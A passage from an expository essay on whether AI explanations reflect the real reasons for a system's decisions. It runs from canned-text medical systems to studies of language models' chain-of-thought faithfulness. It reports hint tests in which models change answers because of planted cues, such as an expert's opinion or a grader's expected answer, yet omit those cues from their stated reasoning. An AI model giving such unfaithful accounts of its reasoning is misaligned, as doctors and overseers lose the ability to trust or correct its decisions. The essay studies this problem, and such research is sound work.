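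TED partly escapes the first objection to canned text, that people can change the program and the text independently. The same trained classifier makes the decision and chooses the explanation, so retraining it on new examples updates both. The simple version also cannot pair a reduced dose with the sentence about finding no reason for one, because no category contains that pair. But someone can still edit the sentences after training, and the classifier may not be using the facts mentioned in them. If nearly all the patients with high calcium in the training data came from one ward, the classifier might learn to rely on the ward instead of the calcium level. It would then put a patient from that ward with normal calcium in category 1, and the doctor would read a true sentence about calcium that had nothing to do with the decision.

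The second objection, that someone has to foresee the questions, still applies. TED explains only why the system made its decision, and only with reasons that are already in the set. If a patient needs less digitalis for a reason that nobody included, the system has to display one of the other reasons. But the builders don't have to write a rule for when each sentence should appear, because the classifier learns this from the examples.

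The third objection, that the program has no model of what its text means, still applies to TED. The classifier handles each explanation only as part of a category number, so if someone swapped two sentences after training, TED would not detect the change, and neither would the toy program.

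## Explanations written by language models

Unlike TED, which selects from sentences that people wrote, a language model composes its own. A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. It writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. If a doctor describes a patient to a chatbot, asks for a dose and then asks why, it will reply with a fluent paragraph that nobody stored in advance.

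Swartout's objection that builders must foresee users' questions is much weaker for language models. The user who was unsure what "stable" kidney function meant could ask. A language model will also respond to a question about why it didn't stop the drug altogether, or to a confused "Oh... uh... uh...". Its builders don't have to list the types of question or write layers of follow-up answers.

A language model usually responds even when it has no suitable answer, so a doctor can rarely tell from its responses where its knowledge ends. If the doctor asks why it didn't recommend another drug, it can give good reasons even if that drug played no part in its calculation. Because a model can produce so many explanations, it matters more whether they accurately describe how it reached its answer.

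### Where the reasons come from

Suppose a model recommends 0.20 milligrams of digitalis and the doctor asks why. The same network that produced the dose produces the explanation, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation, which includes the patient's calcium level of 13 and the model's own recommendation. A sentence about calcium is likely because medical texts often connect calcium with digitalis. The model would be just as likely to write that sentence if it had copied 0.20 from an old note in the patient's record.

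Ordinary training does little to make a language model's explanations match the calculations behind its answers. Developers first train the network to predict text that people wrote, and then to give answers that people rate highly. A plausible explanation does well at both stages, and developers don't compare it with the underlying calculation at either one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says that models' explanations are often plausible but may have no relationship to the computation that led to the decision.

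Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer, because the network processes it before producing the answer. But something in the question may already have pushed the network toward one answer, and the reasoning may then include only evidence for that answer.

A language model's explanation can be false as soon as it appears, whereas drift makes a true sentence false only after a change. A version stamp would not help, because the same version of the network wrote both the answer and the explanation. Joint review would not work well either, since reviewers cannot read the reasons directly from the network's numbers and have no fixed list of sentences to check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input.

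### The hint test

Researchers can still test an explanation by changing the input. In the most common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

In an invented example, researchers ask a language model which change in the blood makes digitalis more dangerous: (A) high glucose, (B) low potassium, (C) low calcium or (D) high iron. The model correctly chooses B. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor of cardiology believes the answer is C, a kind of hint used in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). This time the model chooses C and writes that low calcium makes the heart muscle unstable, without mentioning the professor.

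The researchers count this explanation as unfaithful because it omits what changed the answer. If the model had written that it chose C because of the professor's opinion, they would have counted the explanation as faithful, even though the answer was still wrong. If the model had stayed with B, they would have left the case out, because they measure faithfulness only among changed answers. For example, if a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and appears in the reasoning for 12 of those 30, the faithfulness rate is 40 percent.

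### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. According to Young, they found that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically influenced models' answers to difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention these features in their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models used hints in a question to answer it but wrote that they saw none.

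For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave six types of hint to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed account is not a sign of accuracy.

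Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights. He asked them 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it. The table gives the results for five of the categories and omits the sixth, which only rearranged the answer options and rarely changed an answer.

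| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers with faithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment.

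The choice of judge can change the results greatly. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent, and 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 for the professor hint. Much of the reasoning evidently named the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A doctor reading it would learn that the opinion was in the question but not that it had determined the answer.

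Users also do not always read the reasoning, and those who read only the final answer will often miss the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found almost no cases where the answer mentions the hint but the reasoning does not. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but a simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

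These tests put the hint in the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, also tested information that a model receives from a software tool, such as a search of the user's emails. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county-board vote on resettling refugees and receives either a summary of the user's political views or raw messages from which it has to infer them.

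The researchers took the answers that followed the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the reasoning did so less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw messages than for a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. These scenarios concerned opinions rather than medical facts, but a medical system that searches patients' records would also receive much of its information through tools, so a model's rate on ordinary hint tests may not hold in a hospital.

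Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each piece of relevant information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. They measured how often answers followed the preference with no mention of it in the reasoning. The instruction narrowed the gap between information from the user and information from a tool on seven models but widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models did worse with information from the user, so asking for a more complete explanation is not a dependable remedy.

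### Objections to the hint test

A model might change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint and choose the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a single run is weak evidence about a system whose output varies, and that even asking for an explanation can make the model's answers less accurate.

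In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise the more basic objection that an explanation can leave out the hint and still accurately describe part of the process. They took reasoning that the hint test had classified as unfaithful and replaced it with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many of their settings, and 60 percent in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

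In another experiment, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the question without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable. In the digitalis example, the argument about low calcium would make C more likely even for a model that had never read about the professor, so the argument would be one cause of the answer, but not the only one.

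Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take such increases over a single attempt as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model with an independent one-in-eight chance of mentioning the professor on each attempt would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 88 percent of the time. For two other types of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this counts against luck as the explanation for the increases, but a very low chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would produce the same pattern.

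Their judge was also poor at detecting reasoning that depended on a hint. Only 36 percent of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

An incomplete explanation is not necessarily false, and XPLAIN deliberately left out clerical steps that would not interest a doctor. But a doctor does need to know about the professor's opinion. She will usually read one explanation, not 16, and if it mentions only low calcium, she will check the claim about the heart without asking how much the professor's opinion is worth.

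### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that planted hints will become less informative as models improve and stop following them. They propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model, the predictor, is then given the details of a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts the first model's decision for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent.

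Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The explanations helped predictors for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent, but in 5 to 15 percent of cases the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

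These results are better than the hint tests alone would suggest, but an explanation can help with prediction without giving the actual cause. For example, an explanation about calcium would still help predict many decisions of the imagined classifier that relied on a patient's ward.

Some decisions allow a more direct check of a model's explanation. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini made choices on behalf of various characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* would prefer. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute of the options, then asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on other examples of accurate reports raised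 the correlations to 0.71 and 0.70.

A correlation of 0.71 means the reported weights account for about half of the variation in the estimated weights, compared with about a fifth at 0.46. The reports contained information about the decisions, but a doctor could not treat them as precise measurements.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can add training that rewards true explanations if ordinary training does not. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. When the reasoning did not make this possible, the first model rewrote it, for example to state that a hint had influenced the answer. The training discouraged the model from leaving hints out of its reasoning, but not from relying on them.

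This raised the second model's accuracy by about 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only about 2 points with more general changes to the question. The gains also did not carry over from hints for an answer to hints against one. A model can evidently learn to report a familiar kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining itself in general.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of a model's answers in ordinary requests instead of planting them. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" had misled it, since it made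 the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

They used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether renaming those parameters would change their answer. The trained models improved substantially on new cases and on hint tests they had not been trained on. But they did no better than a stronger model that had only read the same conversation.

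Training the models to write full explanations had mixed results. When Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models to help them make predictions, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. They made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and many were wrong, which is also why the stale calcium sentence was harmful.

Training on explanations can also cause drift. Developers usually collect examples of correct explanations from one version of a model, but training on them changes the model, so some of the examples become false. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines how models explain themselves after this happens. Suppose a model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, and the training example correctly states that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers B either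 way after training, it could repeat the old explanation or correctly report that removing the hint would change nothing.

Researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on three such tasks and penalized changes in its ordinary answers, but some answers changed anyway. Where the old explanations conflicted with the new behavior, the model's own explanations on the three tasks matched the new behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time, whereas canned text does not change when a program's behavior does.

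The adjustment had limits. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations matched its old behavior better than its new behavior. In another experiment, the explanations stayed accurate when at least 70 percent of the training examples matched the model's current behavior, but became much less accurate at 60 percent. Each model learned to answer only questions about what would happen without a particular part of the input.

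### Whether the model represents what it explains

Swartout's third objection, that a program has no conceptual model of the text it displays, does not fit language models well in its original form. A language model's calculations depend on which words it is processing, and it does not look up stored sentences by number. It can define automaticity, or explain calcium by comparison with potassium, without the labels that canned text would need.

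A version of the problem of keeping explanations true to the program remains. An explanation of a dose is about both the heart and the program that chose the dose. A language model could represent the effects of calcium very well and still have nothing connecting its explanation to its own decision.

Guo and colleagues looked inside their trained model for a link between its behavior and its explanations. They copied internal values from its processing of one question into its processing of another, and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, so the parts of the network that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation. In the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53. This is evidence of a real link, but only for one small model on one task. Guo and colleagues do not claim that models are aware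 of their own thinking or have complete access to their computations.

Other researchers have asked whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behavior better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models on data about their own and each other's behavior. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

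The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since one tested free explanations from large models and the other tested yes-or-no predictions from small models after training. If the second result holds more widely, a hospital could train a separate program on records of how a model behaves when its inputs change. It could then use that program to predict when a recommendation would be different, instead of relying on the model's account of itself.
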